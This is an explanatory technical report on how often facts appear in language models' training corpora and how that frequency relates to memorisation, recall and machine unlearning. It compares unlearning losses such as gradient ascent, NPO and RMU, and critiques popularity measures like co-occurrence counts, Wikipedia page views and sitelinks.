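# Fact popularity, memorisation and unlearning in language models

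## What it means for a model to memorise a fact and to unlearn it

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text called the training corpus. During training, the model acquires facts that nobody entered by hand, such as the capital of France. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen piece of knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Some facts appear millions of times in a training corpus and others only once. Most work on unlearning has treated all facts as equally easy to remove, but researchers have begun to test whether this difference in frequency affects how firmly a model holds a fact and how hard the fact is to remove.

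*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) counts how often the names of a country and its capital appear within 200 tokens of each other in Dolma, the open corpus used to train the language model OLMo-7B. France and Paris do so 18,399,078 times, and Aruba and Oranjestad 44,341 times, a ratio of roughly 400 to 1. This difference raises the questions of which fact a model holds more firmly and which is harder to remove. Answering one does not settle the other, because a fact can be easy to suppress even when suppressing it also removes a good deal of other knowledge.

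### Facts, weights and mentions

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, stores facts this way, and *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) builds its unlearning test from questions originally derived from Wikidata triples. A corpus may state the same triple in many ways, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "the French capital, Paris", which makes it hard to count how often a fact appears. The Dolma figures only approximate this frequency, since many passages mention France and Paris without mentioning capitals.

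A model stores facts in its weights (about seven billion numbers in OLMo-7B), not in a table of triples. Training adjusts these weights slightly with every passage of text. Each passage in which "Paris" follows some mention of the French capital makes "Paris" slightly more probable in similar contexts. An experimenter can observe the resulting probability, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the question $x$. The same weights also store many other facts, so nobody can delete one fact the way one deletes a row from a table.

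Mentions are spread very unevenly. Krishnan and colleagues sorted countries and territories by how often each occurs with its capital, then split them into three equal groups. The median count is 1,749,344 in the top group, 202,202 in the middle group and 4,897 in the bottom group. Individual counts range from 1 to almost 28 million, for China and Beijing. Based on the group averages, the top third of the capitals accounts for about 93 per cent of all the co-occurrences. Aruba has the highest count in the bottom group, so dozens of capitals have lower counts. Books follow the same pattern. *Twilight* and its author Stephenie Meyer appear together 209,420 times, while the median among the study's 100 rarely mentioned book–author pairs is 124.

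### Three kinds of memorisation

The word "memorise" covers several different things in this literature, and frequency does not affect them all in the same direction.

Factual recall means correctly answering a question about a fact, where the question's wording need not match the training text. For example, a model that answers "Oranjestad" to a newly worded question about Aruba's capital has recalled the fact. Verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training passage word for word, such as a paragraph of a novel or a line from a contact page. A model may be able to complete a memorised sentence about a person but fail a plain question about them, or answer the question without being able to reproduce any source.

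Repetition encourages verbatim memorisation, and this created a problem for researchers who wanted to find sensitive material. When they extracted memorised text from models, most of what came out was boilerplate and near-duplicate pages. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore defined a measure that discounts whatever the model could have picked up elsewhere. The counterfactual memorisation of a training example $x$ is

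$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a random subset of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on that subset, and $M$ is the model's performance on $x$. If $M$ is the probability of a correct answer, the score is that probability when the model is trained with the example minus the probability when it is trained without it. For example, if the model answers correctly 90 per cent of the time when trained with the example and 30 per cent of the time when trained without it, the score is 0.6.

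For $M$, Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. Retraining once per document would have taken too much compute, so they trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Roughly 100 models had therefore seen any given document, and 300 had not. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65. Formulaic notices about stock options, alike except for the company and the prices, scored under 0.04. Among the 38,000 or so news documents with at least one near-duplicate, the correlation between the number of duplicates and the score was −0.39. Measures based on textual overlap rise with repetition, so a frequent text can be strongly memorised in the verbatim sense and hardly at all in the counterfactual sense.

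Zhang and colleagues give "Paris is a city in France" as an example of common knowledge that the measure does not capture, since removing one page about Paris from the corpus leaves millions of others. Oranjestad would probably also score close to zero, because 44,341 passages are still plenty. The capital that occurs once in Dolma is more likely to score high, provided the model learned it from that single exposure. Zhang and colleagues also found low scores for the hardest texts, which models predicted badly even after training on them. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the fact is very common in the corpus or that the model never learned it.

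### Who wants removal

Unlearning starts from two sets of examples, a forget set to remove and a retain set to keep. *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), is a common test for unlearning methods, with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Its forget set covers the questions about a small share of them, for instance one author in ten. Ideally, the model behaves after unlearning as if it had been trained on the retain set alone. Retraining would achieve this but usually takes too much compute, so the methods below try to approximate the result with far less.

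One reason to make a model unlearn something is privacy law. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points to European and Californian rules that let people demand the deletion of their data. (This is a different Zhang from the author of the memorisation study.) Another reason is copyright, and the usual example is the Harry Potter novels. Safety researchers also want to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. For this purpose, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry.

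These targets differ a lot in popularity. Krishnan and colleagues contrast the fact that Montreal is a city in Canada with the phone number of one of the paper's authors. Such a private detail may appear in a corpus only a few times, if at all, unless it leaks and many sites copy it. Readers quote, review and summarise Harry Potter all over the web, and much hazardous biology overlaps with science that textbooks and journals cover at length. So if popular facts turn out to be harder to remove, the difficulty should mainly affect publishers and safety teams, and less so people who want a phone number removed.

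### The unlearning losses

A loss is a number that training pushes down. Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses, one over the forget set and one over the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight is given to preserving the model's performance on the retain set. Researchers normally use the ordinary training loss for $\ell_r$, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the model gives the right answers. The methods differ mainly in how they treat the forget set. Between them, Krishnan and colleagues and Borisiuk and colleagues use the following six methods.

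Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse, with each step lowering the probability of the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training keeps lowering the fact's probability after the model has lost the fact. In experiments on TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way quickly lost their general abilities and started producing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

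Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as an anchor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Krishnan and colleagues use "gradient ascent" for a method that includes a retain term, which this report calls gradient difference. Borisiuk and colleagues test gradient ascent without a retain term, so results under the same method name in the two papers come from different procedures.

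Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the downward push but lets it fade as the answer becomes less probable than it was at the start. Writing $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the probability under the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

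The NPO gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight, $2p_\theta^\beta/(p_\theta^\beta + p_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. When unlearning starts, $p_\theta$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to about 0.18 once the answer's probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

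This weight depends on how far an answer has fallen, whatever height it fell from. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, regard that as a defect. They argue that strongly memorised items are harder to unlearn and weakly memorised ones easier, and that NPO wastes effort on items that were nearly gone to begin with. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and works with the average log-probability per token, a form that *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) also uses:

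$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. SimNPO is meant to give more weight to answers that are currently more probable. Suppose that one single-token answer starts at a probability of 0.99 and another at 0.05. NPO gives both a starting weight of 1. SimNPO with $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives them weights of about 1 and about 0.1, so it concentrates on the more probable answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Krishnan and colleagues chose for the capitals, the weights are about 1 and 0.85, so most of the difference disappears.

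Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, acts inside the network. At every token a model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers turn into a prediction. RMU pushes the hidden states for forget-set text towards a meaningless target and holds those for retain-set text where they were:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t \in y}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t)\rVert^2\right]$$

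In this formula $h_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same state before unlearning, $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. According to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), RMU can lower scores on the biology part of WMDP without much loss on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Because this result is about removing a whole field, it is weak evidence about whether RMU can single out one fact, such as one capital city among two hundred.

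Refusal training teaches the model to say that it does not know:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IDK}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{“I don't know”} \mid x)\big]$$

Training a model to refuse the questions in the forget set makes the old answers less likely, because a higher probability for the refusal leaves less for the old answer. The loss does not directly make the model less likely to produce the fact in another form, for example when completing a sentence.

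### Scoring an answer

Most of the experiments score answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap, in order, between the words of the model's answer and those of a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, allowing gaps. In the recall version, which Borisiuk and colleagues use, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall} = \frac{\text{words in the longest common sequence}}{\text{words in the reference answer}}$$

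If the reference is "Clarice Starling", the answer "Clarice Starling" scores 1, "Starling" scores 0.5 and "Hannibal Lecter" scores 0. The method takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it is crude. The answer "It is certainly not Paris" scores 1 for recall when the reference is "Paris". A low score is ambiguous because a polite refusal, a plausible wrong city and a string of nonsense all score 0. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that several methods pushed ROUGE scores on TOFU far below the score of a model that had never seen the forget set, because the resulting models' answers were mostly nonsensical.

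ROUGE-L scores from a model that has not undergone unlearning give a first indication of which facts it holds more firmly. Borisiuk and colleagues found that the original LLaMA-3 models recalled popular facts clearly better than obscure ones. They ranked 11,600 facts by the Wikipedia page views of their subjects and tested the models on the top and bottom 15 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.536 on the most popular facts and 0.051 on the least popular, while the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.099 and 0.010.

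These scores also make unlearning harder to study, because a model that scores 0.051 on a set of facts has almost nothing to unlearn. Borisiuk and colleagues therefore trained the model on all the facts before removing any, which brought the 8-billion-parameter model's score close to 1 on both groups. Other researchers do the same with invented facts. The knowledge they then remove is at least partly fine-tuned knowledge, which the model acquired or reinforced in a later, smaller training step. It may not behave like pretrained knowledge, which comes from the original corpus.

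### Two senses of "harder"

A fact can be hard to unlearn because unlearning barely weakens it or because removing it damages other knowledge. Resistance is how little a given amount of unlearning weakens the fact. Collateral damage is the harm unlearning does to knowledge the model is meant to keep. This damage may affect related knowledge, such as other facts about France or other questions whose answer is Paris, or it may reach unrelated subjects and the model's ability to write a coherent sentence.

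Borisiuk and colleagues give two examples from LLaMA-3.1 8B after unlearning. The model still named Clarice Starling as the main character of *The Silence of the Lambs*, and when asked for the capital of France, it replied "LaBaguette". The reply about France counts as a success if the model is scored only on the forget set. Detecting any damage to the rest of the model's knowledge requires questions about other things.

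The two quantities trade off against each other. A higher learning rate or more passes over the forget set will eventually suppress most facts, but will also do more harm to the model's other knowledge. To compare how hard two groups of facts are to remove, an experimenter has to hold something fixed. Krishnan and colleagues compare frequent and rare facts at an equivalent drop in general performance, and find that the frequent ones resist removal more. Borisiuk and colleagues apply identical settings to popular and rare facts and record both quantities. When they used gradient ascent to remove a tenth of the facts from the 8-billion-parameter model, the popular facts fell much further than the rare ones, but removing them also reduced retained knowledge much more. Both papers conclude that popular facts are harder to unlearn, but in the gradient ascent run only the collateral damage supports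 that conclusion.

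## Ways of measuring how popular or frequent a fact is

No text search can count exactly how many times a training corpus states a fact, so researchers instead use counts of names in the corpus, Wikipedia statistics, or a language model's rating. These measure different things, and the reliability of the labels "rare" and "popular" in an unlearning experiment depends on the measure used to assign them.

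The corpus quantities nest inside one another. For a fact with subject $s$ and object $o$, and with $n$ counting passages,

$$n(\text{fact stated}) \;\le\; n(s \text{ and } o) \;\le\; \min\{n(s),\, n(o)\}$$

Passages that state that Paris is the capital of France normally name both, so the number of passages that name both is usually an upper bound on the number that state the fact. The number that name France, or the number that name Paris, is at least as large. Text matching can produce these counts, but somebody has to read the passages to find out how many state the fact. The upper bound can fail if, for example, a passage says "its capital is Paris" and France is named only in a distant title.

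### Counting pairs of names in the training text

Scanning trillions of tokens for every fact would take too long, so Infini-gram, a tool Jiacheng Liu and colleagues published in 2024, uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, much as a dictionary sorts words. All occurrences of "Oranjestad" are therefore next to each other. The program finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, and the distance between them gives the count. For a pair of names, it looks up both and keeps the places where they occur within a chosen distance of each other.

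Building the index takes most of the computing resources. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo-3 models. This took seven days on 16 machines with 380 processor cores each, and turned about 27 terabytes of text into an index of about 50 terabytes.

Krishnan and colleagues used infini-gram to get their co-occurrence counts from an earlier version of the same corpus. Their distance of 200 tokens is very roughly 150 English words. Aruba and Oranjestad co-occur 44,341 times. China and Beijing co-occur 27,999,929 times, which is 631 times as often, and Israel and Jerusalem co-occur 17,605,351 times, which is 397 times as often.

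Krishnan and colleagues give only the totals, so it is unknown how many of these passages state that the city is the capital. Many clearly do not. Journalists use "Beijing" to mean the Chinese government, so an article about a trade dispute can name China and Beijing a dozen times without mentioning capitals. Israel and Jerusalem appear together throughout the Bible and the commentary on it. Some passages deny the fact, because most governments do not recognise Jerusalem as Israel's capital. Oranjestad probably comes up more often in texts that introduce Aruba, such as travel guides and lists of capitals, so a larger share of its passages may say that it is the capital.

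If 1 per cent of the Beijing passages and 10 per cent of the Oranjestad ones state the fact, the counts become about 280,000 and 4,400, and their ratio falls from 631 to 63. The two facts would be equally frequent only if the share for Beijing were 631 times smaller than the share for Oranjestad, which is hard to believe. The contrast between the top and bottom of the list is therefore fairly reliable, but the order of close neighbours is not. Morocco and Rabat have 508,836 co-occurrences and Colombia and Bogotá have 488,553, a gap of 4 per cent that a small difference in these shares could reverse. Reading 200 random passages per pair would be enough to estimate a share of around 10 per cent to within about four percentage points.

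Some of the counts do not match how prominent a fact would ordinarily seem. Ireland and Dublin co-occur 20,868,122 times, more often than France and Paris, although France has more than ten times as many people. This may be because many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin and repeat the address in privacy notices across the web.

Two names have the same co-occurrence count whatever relation one writes between them. Krishnan and colleagues also used ZSRE, a collection of Wikipedia questions about many relations. One of its questions is which studio produced the film *Easy A*, and the answer given is "Will Gluck", the film's director. The two names co-occur 2,092 times, but this count does not measure how often texts in the corpus call Gluck a studio. Similarly, "brewing" and "beer" co-occur 7,161,248 times because almost any text about brewing mentions beer,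 whether or not it describes beer as the product.

Labels based on these counts also depend on the dataset. Krishnan and colleagues sort each of their three datasets separately, so Aruba and its capital Oranjestad are in the low-count group for capitals, while the novel *Divergent* and its author Veronica Roth are in the high-count group for books with fewer co-occurrences (33,856). A capital with 45,243 co-occurrences, 2 per cent more than Oranjestad, falls in the middle group. Comparing results for capitals with results for books therefore requires the raw counts.

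### Aliases, shared names and copies

Exact matching misses other names for the same thing. The book dataset lists Shakespeare's *Othello* under its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, which co-occurs with his name only 128 times, so one of the best-known plays in English falls in the low-count group. *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an international bestseller, is there too. The problem is milder for capitals. Ukraine's capital has 10,397,531 co-occurrences under the spelling "Kyiv", but English-language writers mostly used "Kiev" until a few years ago, and many write "Bogota" without the accent. Such errors put well-known facts among the rare ones, which tends to blur any real difference between the groups.

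Shared names inflate counts. "Mary" co-occurs with "Jesus" 9,009,989 times, but some of those passages are about Mary Magdalene rather than Jesus's mother. Requiring a second name nearby still removes many false matches. For example, a search for "George Town" alone would also find texts about the city in Malaysia, but few of those mention the Cayman Islands within 200 tokens.

A count of single entities lacks this protection. Mozafari and colleagues took each entity's aliases from Wikidata and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reject any alias that commonly refers to something else. This filter should catch "Us" as a name for the United States, for example. They then counted matches for the entity's name and the remaining aliases together, counting overlapping matches only once. The filter reduces false matches, but the count may miss passages that call the country only "the US". The filter also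 applies only to aliases, so the count for a person whose main name is very common can still include mentions of other people.

Entity linking is more thorough. An entity linker uses the surrounding text to assign each mention of an entity to an entry in a database such as Wikidata. A good one assigns "Kiev" and "Kyiv" to the same entry and separates Paris in France from Paris in Texas. However, it has to process the whole corpus. Linkers also often choose the better-known candidate when a name is ambiguous, so some mentions of rare entities are counted as mentions of popular ones. Even a perfect linker would only establish that the two entities in a fact are both present, not that the text states the relation between them.

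Duplicated text also makes corpus counts harder to interpret. A press release on 500 websites adds 500 to the count but contains only one wording of the fact. All 500 copies matter for verbatim memorisation, but 500 different sentences would probably do more to help a model answer a reworded question. A corpus count also matches the number of times a model was trained on the text only if training used each document once, and developers often repeat sources they consider good.

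Fine-tuning can add to the number of times a model sees a fact. Krishnan and colleagues used a version of OLMo-7B that had been fine-tuned on a collection of instructions called Tulu. They left Tulu out of their counts because the counts in Dolma are so much larger. This is reasonable for a common entity like Beijing, but for a pair that occurs only once in Dolma, one extra example would double the count.

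### Wikipedia page views

Page views measure how often people look something up. PopQA, a set of about 14,300 questions that Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, scores each question's popularity by the average monthly views of the Wikipedia page about its subject. Borisiuk and colleagues reused these scores unchanged in UNLamb, the benchmark used in *The Silence of the Facts*.

The score is assigned to the subject, so every fact about that subject gets the same value. A film star's occupation, which nearly every article about her mentions, scores the same as her mother's name. The score also doesn't depend on the object. An obscure horror novel by Stephen King would get a low score, but a model trained on no text about the book might still guess its author. Page views therefore measure how popular an entity is, and they rank facts well only when the facts have similar relations and answers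 that are hard to guess.

The period over which views are counted also matters. Mozafari and colleagues added up the views from July 2015, when the statistics begin, to the end of 2024, when the OLMo training text ends. They give Greenland as an example of an entity whose popularity may have risen since then. Counting later views would raise its score even though the model's training text would be the same.

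Page views also depend on language, because the views of one Wikipedia edition reflect the interests of its readers. An Indonesian singer may have a huge audience but few visitors to her English page. Her English page views may understate how often her name appears in a model's training corpus, depending on how much Indonesian text the corpus contains.

Other benchmarks define rarity differently. Borisiuk and colleagues point to RippleEdits, a test for editing facts in models, which is also based on PopQA but defines rarity by when Wikidata entries changed and how many triples those entries have.

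### Sitelinks

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Unlearning*, measure a fact's popularity by adding the number of sitelinks for both its subject and its object. Their benchmark, DUET, has 28,600 questions. The abstract calls these measures "Wikipedia link counts", which could be mistaken for counts of hyperlinks between articles. A sitelink connects a Wikidata entry to a page about the same thing on a Wikimedia site, usually one language edition of Wikipedia. An entity with articles in 60 editions and no pages on other Wikimedia sites has 60 sitelinks, however many other articles contain hyperlinks to it.

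Sitelinks measure how widely Wikipedia's editions cover an entity. They are less sensitive than page views to a week of news, but a three-sentence article in a small edition adds as much to the count as a long one in English. In some editions, automated programs have created many short articles about places. This matters for DUET because cities are its largest topic, with 9,600 questions, and the main unlearning experiments use them.

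Adding the two numbers can also make a fact about a place count as popular because the place is paired with a much more famous country. A fact whose entities have 300 and 10 sitelinks gets the same score as one whose entities have 155 each. DUET's examples of popular facts include that Cayenne's country is France (a score of 2,445) and that Poland's capital is Warsaw (2,435). Taking the smaller of the two numbers would avoid this problem. It would also reflect the fact that a pair cannot occur more often than its rarer member.

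The scores look too high for the stated definition. Wikipedia has roughly 350 language editions, so even two entities with an article in every edition would reach only about 700. Sister projects such as Wikiquote and Wikivoyage could add some pages, but hardly enough to reach 2,435. The score of 2,443 for Australia and its High Court is even harder to explain, because few editions are likely to have an article about that court. Either the printed scores include something besides sitelinks or they are on a different scale. The sorting into rare and popular may still be sensible, but the scores are not reliable as counts of language editions.

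To build DUET, Borisiuk and colleagues also filtered a set of 57,000 triples, keeping those for which LLaMA-3.1-8B, the main model they tested, already gave an answer close to the right one. DUET's rare group is therefore a poor guide to how well models know rare facts in general.

### Asking a model how well known a fact is

Borisiuk and colleagues checked the sitelink scores against ratings from a larger model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, which scored each fact −1 for "disagree", 0 for "unknown" or 1 for "agree". They describe the ratings as judgements of prominence, but the labels would suit a question about truth just as well. A model can rate an obscure statement as certainly true, so what the ratings measure depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

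Borisiuk and colleagues report that the two signals are strongly correlated, at 80.65 per cent on the forget sets containing 5 per cent of the facts and 81.95 per cent on the cities. Correlation coefficients are not normally percentages. According to the caption of the accompanying chart, 87 of 482 facts differ between an old and a new version of the benchmark's split, so the second figure, $(482-87)/482$, is the overlap between two selections of facts. They do not explain how the two versions differ, or how they obtained 80.65 per cent.

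The strength of an 82 per cent overlap depends on what it compares. If each fact had one of two equally common labels, "rare" or "popular", guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, and 81.95 per cent would correspond to a correlation of 0.64. If the overlap is between two selections, each containing 5 per cent of the same 9,600 facts, chance would produce an overlap of only 5 per cent, so 82 per cent would be much stronger agreement. If the new version does not use the model's ratings, the overlap is not evidence about those ratings.

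Even a clear result would have limited meaning, because Meta developed both the judge and the main model under test and very probably trained them on much the same text. This overlap is an advantage for unlearning research, because the judge may reflect how often a fact appeared in LLaMA-3.1-8B's training text better than Wikipedia does. But agreement between the two models is not independent evidence that a fact is prominent in the world, since any oddity in the shared text could affect both.

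The judge is even less informative about Gemma-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, models from Google and Alibaba that Borisiuk and colleagues also tested. They suggest that Gemma may behave differently partly because Wikipedia popularity matches its training corpus less well. A stronger check would combine a judge from another developer with co-occurrence counts in an open corpus.

### Do a model's judgements follow its training text?

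Because the OLMo training text is public, Mozafari and colleagues could compare models' ratings with actual counts. They drew 5,000 random entities from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They ranked the entities by exposure, the number of times an entity's name or aliases appear in the corpus. They kept the 200 entities with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest from each type, 2,000 in all.

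They asked OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B about popularity in two ways. In the direct version, the model gave each entity a score from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three answers. In the pairwise version, the model named the more popular of two entities and briefly justified its choice, and the majority of three answers decided. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from their matches, turned these decisions into scores. It gives every entity $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ such that

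$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

An entity with twice the strength of another should win two out of three comparisons with it. The pairwise method needed about 4.8 million prompts, even with only 400 entities per type.

The next table gives each signal's rank correlation with exposure, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

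| Signal | All entities | Lowest-exposure groups | Highest-exposure groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct rating, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct rating, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise rating, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise rating, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgements follow exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations do not test this directly, because each one is between exposure and another signal, and none is between a model's judgement and page views. For the 32B model's pairwise ratings, the two reported correlations with exposure, 0.795 and 0.755, are compatible with a correlation between judgement and page views anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 1. A direct test would check whether the model ranks entities with many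 mentions but few page views above those with few mentions but many page views.

The lowest-exposure groups do support a narrower conclusion, that the models' judgements contain some information about exposure that page views lack. If page views were the only link between the judgements and exposure, their correlation in these groups could hardly exceed about 0.1, but the observed pairwise values are 0.28 and 0.31. The relation is weak and uneven, reaching 0.54 for products with the smaller model but only about 0.14 for people with either model, which is roughly twice the standard error for 200 entities. The extra information could also be a kind of fame that page views miss, such as that of a household brand whose page few people visit.

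The values for all entities are high largely because the researchers left out the middle 4,600 entities of each type, so the values mainly measure how well each signal separates the two extremes. A signal that ranked every high-exposure entity above every low-exposure one, but ordered the entities at random within each group, would still score 0.75. Page views average 0.755. They separate very frequent entities from very rare ones well, which is enough for an experiment on the top and bottom of a popularity ranking. They are much worse at ordering entities within either group, so a curve of forgetting against page views among rare facts alone would mean little.

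### When the training corpus is secret

Meta and Google have not published the training text for LLaMA and Gemma, so outsiders cannot count how often a fact appears in it. One substitute is to count in an open corpus such as Dolma. Large web corpora draw on overlapping sources, so a pair that is very common in one is probably common in another, but the exact counts differ.

Another substitute uses the probabilities that a model assigns to an entity's name. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) defines the familiarity of an entity $e$, whose name has the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$, as the average log-probability of those tokens without any question around them:

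$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{\log p_\theta(t_1, \dots, t_L)}{L}$$

Across 22 models, the average rank correlation between this number and Wikipedia page views was 0.70, with a range of 0.51 to 0.85. Larger models and models trained on broader web text had higher correlations. These results support using page views as a rough measure for models with closed corpora, but the wide range suggests that page views may not suit every model equally well.

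The measure needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide. It also depends on the wording of the name. The title of a novel called *Crash* gets a high probability because "crash" is an ordinary word, and the last few tokens of a long title are often easy to predict from the first. Like page views, the measure gives one score to the whole entity, so it cannot distinguish a well-known fact about France from an obscure one.

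### What each measure can stand for

| Measure | Reasonable use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–object co-occurrences in the model's own corpus, as in Krishnan and colleagues | Separating common from rare facts that share a relation | Includes passages that do not state the fact; misses aliases; unsafe for close ranks |
| The same count with entity linking | As above, with variant and shared names handled better | Linker errors; cost; still no check of the relation |
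| Mentions of one entity and its aliases, as in Mozafari and colleagues | How often a model has met a subject or an object | Does not distinguish facts about the same entity |
| Page views of the subject, as in PopQA and UNLamb | Public interest in the subject; separating the extremes | Ignores the object and the relation; drifts; orders rare entities poorly |
| Sitelinks of subject plus object, as in DUET | How widely Wikipedia's editions cover the two entities | One famous entity can dominate; all editions count equally; DUET's printed scores do not fit the definition |
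| Probability of the entity's name | A rough check on page views when the corpus is closed | Sensitive to ordinary words and long names; needs token probabilities |
| A model's own rating | What models with similar training treat as well known | Depends on the prompt; a judge from the same family is not independent evidence |

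## What counts in real training corpora show about recall

Language models recall frequently mentioned facts better than rare ones. Researchers have found this pattern with document counts from open corpora, with Wikipedia page views and with votes on film sites. It is less clear how much of the difference frequency itself causes, and whether a model that cannot answer a question about a rare fact has stored the fact anyway.

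### Accuracy and document counts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two public sets of factual questions. They picked out the main entity in each question and the one in its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?". They then ran an entity linker over the training corpora and counted the documents that mention both. They dropped questions with no such document, because a count of zero probably meant the linker had made a mistake.

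They also read a sample of 300 documents, one for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. A count of 1,000 documents therefore includes roughly 330 that give the answer.

BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both entities, and more than 55 per cent when ten thousand did. Each tenfold increase in documents thus added about ten percentage points. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

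Kandpal and colleagues then asked how large a model would have to be to do well on rare facts. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size ($R^2 = 0.98$). Extending the line to human accuracy gives more than $10^{18}$ parameters, almost six million times the size of BLOOM-176B. The paper's introduction gives one quadrillion ($10^{15}$), a thousand times smaller. Neither number is much use as a forecast, because the models used to fit the line differ in size by a factor of only about 300, and extending it assumes that developers change nothing except size.

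### Page views and film votes

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested ten models on PopQA, whose questions cover 16 relations, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35 per cent of all questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, it answered 19 per cent correctly, compared with 16 per cent for a model with 20 billion parameters and 15 per cent for one with 6 billion. Mallen and colleagues concluded that increasing model size mainly improves recall of popular facts.

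In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the same Wikipedia text. The larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 chunks of text, but hardly better at rarer facts. This seems to conflict with the steady gains that Kandpal and colleagues found on rare facts, but the two studies may mean different things by "rare". Mallen and colleagues suggest that models reliably recall facts above some threshold of popularity, and that this threshold is lower for larger models. If so, whether a larger model helps depends on how close the tested facts are to the threshold for models of that size.

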